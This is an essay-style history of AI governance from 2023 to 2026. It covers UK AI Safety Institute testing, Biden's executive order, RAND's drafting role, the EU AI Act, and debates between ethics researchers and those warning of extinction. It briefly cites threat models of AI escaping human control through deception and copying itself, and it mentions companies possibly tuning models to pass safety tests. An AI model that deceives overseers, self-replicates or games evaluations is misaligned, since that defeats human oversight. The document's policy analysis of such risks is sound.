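The institute's first problem was that nobody had agreed on what access to the companies' models meant. Officials asked for the models' weights, which would have let them examine the systems much more deeply, and the companies refused. According to TIME, the officials dropped the request when they realised they could run the tests they wanted through a chat window, and privately admitted it had been a mistake to ask.

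The testers then had to stop the companies from watching the tests, because a company that saw the questions might adjust its model to pass. Under a compromise, the companies agreed not to log the tests or ask individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to type in classified information. To find out whether a model could help with a dangerous virus, for instance, they could ask about a harmless virus that required similar skills.

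GovAI's work on structured access, including a January 2022 paper by Toby Shevlane, could have helped officials see that they might not need the model weights. TIME's account contains no sign that it did, and the officials seem to have learned this by negotiating.

By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, including at least three leading ones before their release. It had about ten times the budget of its American counterpart. But it could not certify that a model was safe, it often kept its results private, and it had no legal power to make a company do anything. Labour, which defeated Sunak in 2024, had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but a year later it had not introduced them.

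The government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. That same week, Britain signed an agreement with Anthropic to use AI in public services, Meyer (2025) reported in Fortune's *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*. The institute says it still tests leading models before release and advises ministers. It is no longer the government's only prominent AI body. In 2026 the prime minister set up a new AI Taskforce under the scientist Patrick Vallance, whose main aims include growth and better public services, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*.

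Several people involved in 2023 now have ties to the companies they dealt with. Rajkumar works on international policy at Anthropic. According to *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* (2025), Sunak sought clearance for a paid job there as a senior adviser from ACOBA, the committee that vetted former ministers' appointments. These jobs came later, so they don't prove anything about motives in 2023, but people who thought the companies were too close to the government then won't find them reassuring.

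GovAI has kept supplying staff. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), some of that year's fellows and visiting researchers moved to the institute, and GovAI lent more people than before to the technology department and other bodies. About 60% of its former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. GovAI doesn't say how many of them work at the institute. They may be a small part of its staff, since it already had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024.

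The institute made Leung its chief technology officer in 2024, while the Conservatives were in power. By December 2025 she was also the Labour prime minister's adviser on AI, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

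## What did Washington and Brussels use in 2023?

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. RAND's part in writing it is better documented than any other think tank's. CSET's main link to the order was a former employee who worked in the White House, and GovAI's links were weaker. Negotiators in Brussels agreed on the EU's AI Act that December. GovAI says only that its report on open-source models was mentioned in the talks.

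### What the order asked of developers

An executive order tells federal agencies how to use powers they already have. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law from the 1950s that gives the government some control over industry for national defence. He gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies building the most powerful models.

*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the US executive order, defined "dual-use foundation models" as large models with many uses that were good at seriously dangerous tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to be good at them. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. The definition covered models even if they had safeguards.

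Officials can't easily tell whether an unfinished model will be dangerous, so the order used amounts of computing as a stopgap until Commerce wrote its own criteria:

| Who had to report | Threshold | What they had to report |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of large models | More than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in training | Training plans, protection of the model's weights, and results of red-team tests |
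| Developers of models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10<sup>23</sup> calculations | The same |
| Owners of large computing clusters | A theoretical maximum of 10<sup>20</sup> calculations per second in one data centre, with fast connections | Location and total computing power |
| American cloud companies, under rules that Commerce was to propose | A foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks | The customer's identity and the training run |

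The thresholds for large models and clusters fit together. The smallest reportable cluster, running at its theoretical maximum speed, would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to do the 10<sup>26</sup> calculations that made a model reportable. Real training runs are slower, but the government would know the locations of the clusters that could produce such a model within weeks or months.

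Until NIST had written guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report what their own tests showed about biological weapons, software flaws, attempts to influence events and a model's ability to copy itself. Shevlane and colleagues had listed similar dangers in May. But leading developers were already testing for some of them, so officials could have got the list from the companies.

The reporting section did not require a licence, so a company could report an alarming test result and release the model anyway.

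The order also directed NIST to work with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation to help make testbeds available. CSET's Arnold and Toner had asked for a national testbed in 2021, but testbeds are a common idea, so the resemblance is weak evidence that they influenced the order.

### Whom did the officials credit?

The White House's own account centres on the president. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order*, reported that Biden told his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, that they couldn't "move at a normal government pace". His Cabinet discussed AI at two meetings, and so did his science advisers. Biden questioned technology executives and campaigners. Civil rights groups and trade unions pressed the White House to deal with harms AI was already causing.

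Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, said Biden had been alarmed by fake images of himself and by software that can clone a voice from three seconds of speech. The article mentions no think tanks. The outside work Reed discussed most was a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI, which he and Biden had watched at Camp David. *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023) cites aides who said Barack Obama had helped draft the policy.

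These accounts are good evidence of what made Biden care about AI. They are less helpful on who worked out the details, since neither president is likely to have drafted the clause on network speeds in data centres.

Ben Buchanan, whom Jason Matheny had brought from CSET to help craft AI policy, was closer to the details. At the CSIS event in December 2024, he traced the order to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding paper that the White House science office had published before ChatGPT's release. He gave the sociologist Alondra Nelson and her team much of the credit for the blueprint, and said the order made much of its vision more concrete.

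The text of the order supports Buchanan's claim of continuity. It lists the blueprint among the steps it builds on, and it covers discrimination, privacy and workers' rights as well as dangerous models. Buchanan did have a reason to stress continuity, because he was replying to a suggestion that different administrations might have written Biden's AI documents. He was a former CSET employee in a responsible job, but it would be an exaggeration to call the whole order CSET's work, when so much of it came from people with other concerns.

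### RAND's drafts

In December 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that RAND had played a key role in the order. Senator Ted Cruz repeated the findings in a letter to Matheny, by then RAND's president (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to the letter, Politico found that a senior RAND scientist and other staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4, which contains the reporting duties. Cruz added that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help a few days before Biden signed the order.

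RAND's spokesperson described a smaller contribution, saying it had made initial recommendations for some of the order's provisions. RAND later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but that its researchers had provided expertise when policymakers asked for it.

The two sides agree that RAND contributed but disagree about how much. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a think tank can send several pages of draft text that officials then rewrite. Only comparing the drafts with the final order would settle the question. RAND's admission is better evidence than most claims of influence, because RAND was replying to criticism and had good reason to play down its part.

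Cruz also argued that the order included all six recommendations that RAND's Jeff Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. That was less than six weeks before Biden signed the order, so the White House may already have settled on some of these measures. If RAND was helping with the drafts by then, Alstott may have been recommending things he knew were in them. The match makes it likely that RAND and the White House agreed by September, but either could have persuaded the other.

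RAND evidently didn't get everything its staff wanted. Alstott had circulated a proposal to congressional staff for licensing AI developers, and the order's reporting rules stopped well short of licensing. This may have more to do with the limits of executive orders than with RAND, because a licensing system would probably have needed a new law.

Cruz also objected to RAND's funding. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023, which Matheny put into a training programme and a research fund for technology and security. Open Philanthropy says a second gift, of $10.5 million, also supported RAND's graduate school and a new centre for China studies. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) dates this gift to October, the month Biden signed the order, so it can hardly have paid for much of the drafting. The April gift could have paid for some of it,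 though neither the foundation nor Cruz says it did.

Cruz's total of $16 million is correct. But he was wrong to call Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning firms like Anthropic and OpenAI, though Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

Matheny's own position is harder to defend. In September 2023 he became a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, so he had a formal role at a company that the order would cover while his staff were advising on the order. RAND says he had no part in that advice. If so, the conflict is smaller, but it remains because he ran RAND and decided how to spend Open Philanthropy's gifts.

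It is less clear that Anthropic gained anything. The reporting rules added work for the largest developers but not for smaller ones. Cruz believed the order would protect established companies, but his letter doesn't explain how the reporting rules would do so.

RAND's standing with officials came from its work for the government since the 1940s, not from these donors, so the White House already knew to call RAND when it needed help quickly. Open Philanthropy's money helped RAND expand its work on technology, and RAND's president had spent two years building CSET. For a donor who wanted to reach officials quickly in 2023, supporting an old institution seems to have worked at least as well as founding a new one.

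### Witnesses in Congress

Members of Congress heard from several of these people in 2023. Matheny appeared before a Senate committee in March and the House science committee on 22 June, submitting the *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) for the June hearing. Dewey Murdick, then CSET's director, also testified at that hearing, so the House committee heard from both people who had run CSET. Such invitations suggest trust, though committees also invite witnesses they expect to disagree with.

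GovAI reached Congress mostly through other people's testimony. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, cited *Frontier AI Regulation* in Senate testimony in July 2023, the month it came out. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, cited it in the House in December, after Biden had signed his order. Bengio's citation shows how fast the paper spread among experts, but not that Congress used it.

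That autumn the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held nine "AI Insight Forums", mostly behind closed doors, where senators could hear from executives, academics and campaigners. Anton Korinek, an economist who worked with GovAI, spoke about AI's effects on jobs. The Brookings Institution, a much older think tank, published his statement, dated 1 November, so GovAI shares the credit with Brookings.

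These witnesses also had very little to influence. Congress was still in the early stages of debating AI, as Boak and O'Brien noted, and it passed no general law on the subject that year. The witnesses may have educated some senators, but we have no statute to compare with their advice.

### Comments to the agencies

Federal agencies often ask for public comment before they make policy, and GovAI answered at least three such requests or consultations. It advised the Commerce Department on AI accountability (how outsiders can check what companies say about their systems) and, separately, on chip export controls. It also wrote to the White House science office about national priorities for AI.

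Anyone can submit a comment, so these submissions show that GovAI had advice to offer, but they are little evidence of whether officials wanted it. GovAI doesn't claim that any agency adopted it. Ben Garfinkel and Markus Anderljung also met policymakers in Washington, but GovAI doesn't name the policymakers or say what came of the meetings.

GovAI became involved in standards later, when it joined a NIST consortium in January 2024. It could then comment on the guidance that Biden had ordered, but only as one of more than 200 members. GovAI also said it hoped to hire one or two researchers in Washington during 2024. It had been trying to influence the American government without a permanent team there, which helps to explain why it has far fewer visible results than RAND.

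### The late fight over the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and based most of its rules on what people would use a system for. Software that screens job applicants, for instance, would face much stricter rules than a spam filter. A model like the one behind ChatGPT fits this scheme badly because it can do either job, and its developer may never learn which one a customer chose.

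In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put duties on the developers of these models as well. France, Germany and Italy resisted in November and proposed codes of conduct instead, partly out of concern for European developers. The negotiators reached a compromise in December:

- Developers of general-purpose models must document how their models work, respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data.
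- Developers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", must also test them for dangers, report serious incidents and protect them from theft.
- Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the basic duties, unless the model belongs to the most powerful group.

GovAI says its report on open-source models, by Seger and colleagues, "is referenced in the EU AI Act trilogue", the negotiations between the Parliament, the member governments and the Commission. The report came out in September, early enough that it could have influenced the negotiations. The compromise also fits the report's argument, since the compromise treats openness as mostly good but makes an exception for the most capable models.

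But GovAI doesn't say who mentioned the report, in what document or for what purpose. A negotiator could have cited it in support of a position that lost. Other people were also arguing that the most powerful open models needed stricter rules. GovAI's claim that its survey reached EU policymakers is no more specific, so the only evidence of its influence in Brussels is its own account.

In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit active in Brussels, published a plan under which a developer's duties would increase in tiers with the capability of its models. The final Act has two tiers, and the plan came before the compromise, so it could have influenced the negotiators. But by October the member governments were considering tiers too, and the idea is a fairly obvious way to spare small developers, so the resemblance alone can't show whose version the negotiators used.

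Support for covering general-purpose systems in the Act extended beyond the groups focused on catastrophic risk. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letter calling for a six-month pause, had wanted the Act to cover them since 2021. In April 2023 AI Now's leaders and Timnit Gebru also argued publicly against exempting them, because of harms such as discrimination. The two camps disagreed about a great deal, but their agreement on this point probably made the rules more likely to survive the November dispute. It also makes dividing the credit between them almost impossible.

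By the grades of evidence used for the British case, RAND's part in the order is the only one here that rests on more than a job title, a resemblance or a group's own claim:

| Case | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| RAND and Biden's order | Press report of written drafts, and RAND's admission that it gave recommendations | Strong that it contributed, weak on how much survived |
| CSET and Biden's order | Former employee Ben Buchanan in the White House | Moderate |
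| CSET's testimony to Congress | Invitation to a House hearing | Weak, since no law followed |
| *Frontier AI Regulation* in Congress | Citations by two outside witnesses | Weak |
| GovAI's comments to agencies | The submissions themselves | Weak, with no adoption claimed |
| GovAI and the AI Act | GovAI's own statement | Weak |
| The Future Society and the AI Act | An earlier proposal that resembles the result | Weak |

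### What lasted

In April 2024 two RAND researchers pointed out that a new president could overturn Biden's order, and suggested that Congress consider something more permanent. Congress didn't act, and Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In December 2024 Buchanan had predicted that there would be "far more continuity than not continuity" between the two administrations' AI policies.

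For more than a year he seemed to be wrong. Then in 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that was very good at hacking, and the White House reconsidered, according to CIO Dive. Fortune (2026) reported that officials were again interested in testing models, but now talked about immediate threats to national security and much less about ethics or existential risk.

In June 2026, Trump signed a new executive order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release, according to *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026). An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, which technology executives and some of Trump's advisers thought too long. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials use classified tests of models' cyber abilities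 to decide which ones to cover, whereas Biden's order initially relied on the amount of computing.

The Congressional Research Service found that some of the tasks in the new order resemble those in Biden's. The main difference is that companies may refuse to take part. The service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warns that a major developer's refusal could leave gaps. Biden's order required companies to report, but the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic let the government's AI Safety Institute run before release were already voluntary.

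The Commerce Department still has a centre for AI safety, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its independence is in some doubt because the administration recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

The European rules have proved more durable. Developers of new general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported in June 2026 that the EU had delayed other important parts of the Act after companies complained that they could hold back innovation. But the duties on general-purpose models can be removed only if the Commission proposes it and both the Parliament and the member governments agree. Biden's order lasted less than 15 months because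 his successor could revoke it without anyone else's agreement.

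## How did ethics institutes respond to talk of extinction?

Some people who wanted the EU to regulate general-purpose models thought talk of human extinction was a mistake. They worked at AI Now, DAIR and similar institutes that study the harms of AI systems already in use. In spring 2023, politicians and journalists suddenly wanted to know whether AI might kill everyone. Most of these institutes had done little work on that question but plenty on other problems, and American officials already knew some of that work.

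### What they had ready by 2022

Much of their work was about checking automated systems before they hurt people. In 2018 AI Now published a framework for algorithmic impact assessments, in which a public agency works out how a system is likely to affect people. Data & Society's researchers followed in 2021 with a report on designing such assessments in the public interest. In 2019, before DAIR existed, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell, Deborah Raji and six colleagues proposed "model cards", short documents where users can read what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people.

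The Ada Lovelace Institute surveyed the British public about facial recognition in 2019. In 2021 it convened a panel of experts to inform a white paper on AI regulation, which the British government promised for early 2022 but did not publish until March 2023. In early 2022 the institute made 18 recommendations for strengthening the EU's AI Act (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023), and that June it called for new laws on biometric technologies.

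At Cambridge, Stephen Cave of the Leverhulme Centre and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2019 that researchers should connect near-term and long-term concerns, because decisions made now can limit people's later choices.

Most of the practical work, like CSET's papers on AI accidents, assumed that somebody knew what a system was for. Data & Society (2023) told the White House that its existing safeguards also applied to newer generative models. That is right for an employer who uses a chatbot to screen job applicants, but less helpful to the chatbot's developer, who may not know what it will be used for.

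### Advisers and endnotes

In November 2021 Lina Khan, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), appointed three AI Now researchers as senior advisers on AI. According to the FTC, Meredith Whittaker had studied the companies that profit from AI, Amba Kak had studied biometric regulation, and Sarah Myers West had studied technology and labour. They joined an informal strategy group that advised the agency's technologists and policy staff. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Chair Khan Brings on AI Policy Advice From NYU Researchers* (2021) presented the appointments as a sign that the agency would pay more attention to technologies such as facial recognition.

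This is the same kind of evidence as the White House jobs held by people from CSET, and it has the same limits. By April 2023 Kak and Myers West were writing for AI Now again.

The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), a non-binding paper that Ben Buchanan later called a source of Biden's order, provides better evidence. It set out five principles, including protection from unsafe systems and from algorithmic discrimination, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. An endnote on designing impact assessments lists four works, including AI Now's 2018 framework and Data & Society's 2021 report. Another endnote cites the paper on model cards.

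The White House science office had spent a year collecting opinions. Gebru and an AI Now fellow spoke on its panels, and Data & Society met officials and answered a request for information about biometrics. Many others also contributed, and the White House's *Listening to the American People* records 130 responses to that request and meetings with companies including Google and Microsoft.

The endnote is a citation in an official text from before ChatGPT, but it lists four proposals and doesn't show that officials took anything in particular from any one of them. The clearest official citation of GovAI's work on frontier AI came in 2024.

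### Four replies in 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It drew more than 30,000 signatures, according to *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023). The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper in which Gebru, Mitchell, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major had warned about large language models, and the four were unhappy to be cited.

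They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify machine-made media, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. But they thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" drowned these out. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they attributed the harm to what people and companies do with automated systems, so they wanted regulators to require transparency, hold companies accountable and stop them exploiting workers.

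The point about responsibility is serious, because someone who thinks of AI as a mind that may get out of control will ask how to restrain it and may forget to ask who built it and who profits from it.

In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell raised a more practical objection, that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. That July, Anderljung and colleagues suggested one possible answer, a limit on the computing used in training. Gebru was open to slowing companies down. In a Communications of the ACM interview, she was asked about a bill to require impact assessments and complained that reactive laws "don't slow anyone down".

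In April, Kak, Myers West, Gebru and several colleagues turned to the AI Act. The European Commission's original draft had effectively exempted the developers of general-purpose models from several requirements, according to the Mozilla Foundation. In *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”* (2023), they argued against this exemption. The AI Now Institute summarised their case:

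- The law should cover general-purpose AI of all kinds, because a rule written for chatbots would soon be out of date.
- These models carry risks of their own, which the companies that build products on them can't fully remove.
- Regulators should therefore hold the original developers responsible for their data and design choices, from the start of development.
- A developer should not escape responsibility by adding a standard disclaimer.
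- The law should not endorse a narrow set of tests, because companies could pass them as a box-ticking exercise.

Suppose a small company builds a recruitment tool on another firm's model, and the tool turns out to favour men. The small company can't inspect the model's training data or afford to retrain it, so a law that regulated only the recruitment tool would put the duty on the party least able to fix the problem. This argument doesn't depend on any view about extinction, and it would apply equally well if the problem were that the model could design pathogens.

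The Ada Lovelace Institute took a more conciliatory line in July. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), it contended that known harms and "putative 'existential' risks" would probably need the same institutional capabilities. It made 18 recommendations to the government and its new Taskforce, including:

- a legal duty on regulators to take account of the government's AI principles, and to report on their progress
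- an ombudsman to help people whom AI systems had harmed
- much more money for regulators, on the scale of the tens of millions of pounds a year spent on overseeing aviation or medicines
- compulsory reports from developers of foundation models
- clearer law on who is liable when a system does harm

Ada reasoned that many British regulators could act only when somebody used or sold a product, so they might be unable to reach the developer of the underlying model, even if the developer was best placed to fix a fault. An official could have started on several of these proposals straight away, which was not true of most of GovAI's work before 2023. But the duty on regulators and the compulsory reports would probably have needed an AI law, which the government was not planning.

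Ada had also asked the government to fund charities, unions and vulnerable groups to take part in the summit, and to define AI safety broadly. More than 100 organisations and individuals evidently thought the government had done neither. On 30 October they published an open letter to Rishi Sunak calling the summit "a missed opportunity" (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*). The signatories included AI Now, Amnesty International and trade union federations from Britain, America and Europe.

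The signatories complained that the summit shut out the people AI affected most, while the companies building frontier systems helped shape the rules. They wanted governments to deal with unfair loan decisions, police surveillance and algorithms that sack workers. They also wrote that solving present problems would "lay the foundations for managing future risks".

### Is extinction too unlikely to matter?

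Critics in 2023 often treated three claims as one: that extinction is unlikely, that talking about it distracts people from present harm, and that such talk helps large companies. A reader can accept any of these without the others.

Alex Hanna, a colleague of Gebru's at DAIR, wrote with Bender in Scientific American that the real threat was wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography, not AI's "imagined potential to wipe out humanity". *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues more carefully that a "rogue human" with AI's help is likely to be able to do whatever a rogue AI might do, and much earlier, so governments should worry about people first.

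The philosopher Huw Price, the Leverhulme Centre's first academic director, gives the best reply to the claim that extinction is unlikely. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), he accepts that a danger may be improbable but argues that the worse it is, the less probable it has to be before we can ignore it. For example, the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in freezing weather did not need to prove that it would explode.

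Price borrows a limit on acceptable risk from commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. In a survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. That is 500,000 times the aviation figure. Even if the researchers overestimated the risk a thousandfold, it would still be 500 times the limit.

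The 5% is the weak point, because engineers had designed the Challenger's parts and had some data on how they behaved in the cold, while nobody has observed a superhuman AI. Price replies that risk managers often have to rely on rough and disputed judgments, since doing nothing is also a choice. I think that is enough reason for somebody to study the danger, but it doesn't establish how much a government should spend on it, or whether the money should go to pauses, tests or audits.

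### Does it distract people from present harm?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online survey experiments with 10,800 people. They randomly assigned participants to groups. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about immediate harms such as bias, and a third read about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

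Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely this was and how large the impact would be, though not every experiment included all three questions. If talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, those who read about it should have become less worried about those harms.

| Experiment in 2024 | Participants | Effect of extinction headlines on views of immediate harms |
|---|---|---|
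| February | 3,000 Americans | AI seemed slightly more capable of causing them (up 0.18 on a five-point scale) |
| May | 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | Their impact seemed smaller (down 0.42 on a ten-point scale), a borderline result |
| June | 4,800 Americans | No clear change |

The headlines made people see AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale in February and June. But people in all groups still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

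The May result is the only real support for the distraction claim. After statistical adjustment, its p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and the larger June experiment did not repeat it. But half of the May participants were British and all of the June participants were American, so the June experiment can't rule out an effect in Britain.

Emma Hoes seems not to have wanted this result. She referred to "sci-fi doom" when she announced it. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* welcomed the finding but expressed annoyance at the phrase. Hoes's co-author, Fabrizio Gilardi, told the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

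These experiments are good evidence about people who have just read a few headlines, but AI Now and its allies mostly complained about how governments, newspapers and donors spend their time and money. An editor with one free page has to choose between two dangers, even if readers can worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction between the public and institutions, and treats the effect on institutions as an open question.

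In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) looked at institutions and found largely unsupported the claim that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms. (Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute.) They noted that Biden's order dealt with bias and fraud as well as catastrophe, and that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They also noted that searches for AI ethics had held steady or grown and that ethics groups still had funding. They conceded that some distraction could occur, since a government may have to choose between, say, cleaning up biased data and guarding against a superhuman system.

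The Bletchley summit is the critics' best example. It had a fixed number of hours and seats over two days, so every session on loss of control took time from other topics. An executive order can be lengthened to fit more topics, as Biden's was.

The lack of British legislation is harder to blame on talk of extinction. The government had already decided in its March white paper to put no new legal duties on regulators at first, months before Sunak made AI safety his theme. Ada's proposals would have faced the same resistance even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

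### Does it help large companies?

Critics suggest that a warning that a product could end the world also advertises how powerful the product is. The journal Nature argued in a 2023 editorial that such warnings attract investment, weaken the case for regulation and let a small group of executives dominate the debate. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* adds that the executives who signed the extinction statement were best placed to gain wealth and power from AI. Others feared, as with licensing, that the resulting rules would protect the leading firms.

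Swoboda and colleagues reply that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment in generative AI, which rose almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, because it showed investors a popular product. Tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of what they sold. Frightening politicians is also a risky way to avoid regulation, because it may prompt them to regulate.

The comparison with tobacco is less reassuring than it looks, because the heads of the leading AI companies did sign a statement about extinction. They also discussed the risks with Sunak in person, and unions and charities could not easily get such a meeting. But the company heads would probably have met him anyway, because their companies owned the models his government wanted to test.

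A company can also benefit from the opposite argument. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Meta gave its models away, so it could lose a lot from rules against releasing dangerous ones. Whether talk of extinction helps a company therefore depends on its business, and the company's interest is not evidence for or against the danger.

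### Where the two camps agreed

In 2023 more than 250 people signed a statement from the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), an academic meeting on the social effects of AI. They asked policymakers to use the methods researchers already had for designing and auditing AI systems. Gebru, Myers West and staff from Data & Society and Ada signed it. So did David Krueger, who joined Britain's Taskforce that year, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had also signed the pause letter. The statement didn't mention extinction, which helped it attract this range of signatories.

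The camps' detailed proposals overlapped too:

| Subject | Ethics institutes | GovAI and its co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Impact assessments covering many kinds of harm | Audits and red teams, mainly for dangerous abilities |
| Developers' duties | Responsibility for data and design from the start | Safety standards from before training |
| Reports to government | From all foundation model developers operating or selling in Britain (Ada) | From frontier developers |
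| Self-regulation | Not enough | Unlikely to be enough |
| Standard tests | Beware of box-ticking | Necessary but not sufficient |

Ethics institutes and the groups warning of extinction differed most over which harms to look for and who should decide. An auditor from an ethics institute would check whether a model insults disabled people, while an auditor from the other camp would check whether it can write a computer virus. Both would need a legal right to inspect the company, which neither had in 2023.

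Some writers had tried to connect AI's present harms with the risk of extinction before people treated the two as competing subjects. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make catastrophes more likely. If software spreads lies about vaccines, for instance, a country may cope worse with a deadly pandemic. Brauner and Chan's *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (August 2023) also argues for discussing both subjects.

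Some institutes moved further towards frontier AI than others. Ada moved furthest, publishing work in 2023 on foundation models, how companies release them and who should be accountable for them. The Leverhulme Centre had studied long-term risks since it opened. AI Now studied the same models as GovAI but treated them mainly as a problem of corporate power. Data & Society wanted to apply the Blueprint to these models, while DAIR rejected the premise of the extinction debate.

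### The division in 2026

The argument has become less bitter in some places but has not ended. AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies the harms of automated decisions, now takes long-term risks seriously. But its *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) objects to the attention that superintelligence gets when existing models already need urgent governance. It also finds gaps in effective altruism's account of social and political problems.

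Campaigners have a practical reason to take up the ethicists' subjects. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reported that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public action. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose more after messages about jobs, relationships or mental health. This fits Hoes and Gilardi's findings about people's worries.

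In Washington, both camps have lost influence to officials whose main concern is national security, and the Blueprint remains on an archived website. The danger of hacking, which revived officials' interest in testing models, falls partly within each camp's concerns. GovAI's researchers had listed it among their extreme risks, but it is also a present harm to a hospital whose computers stop working.
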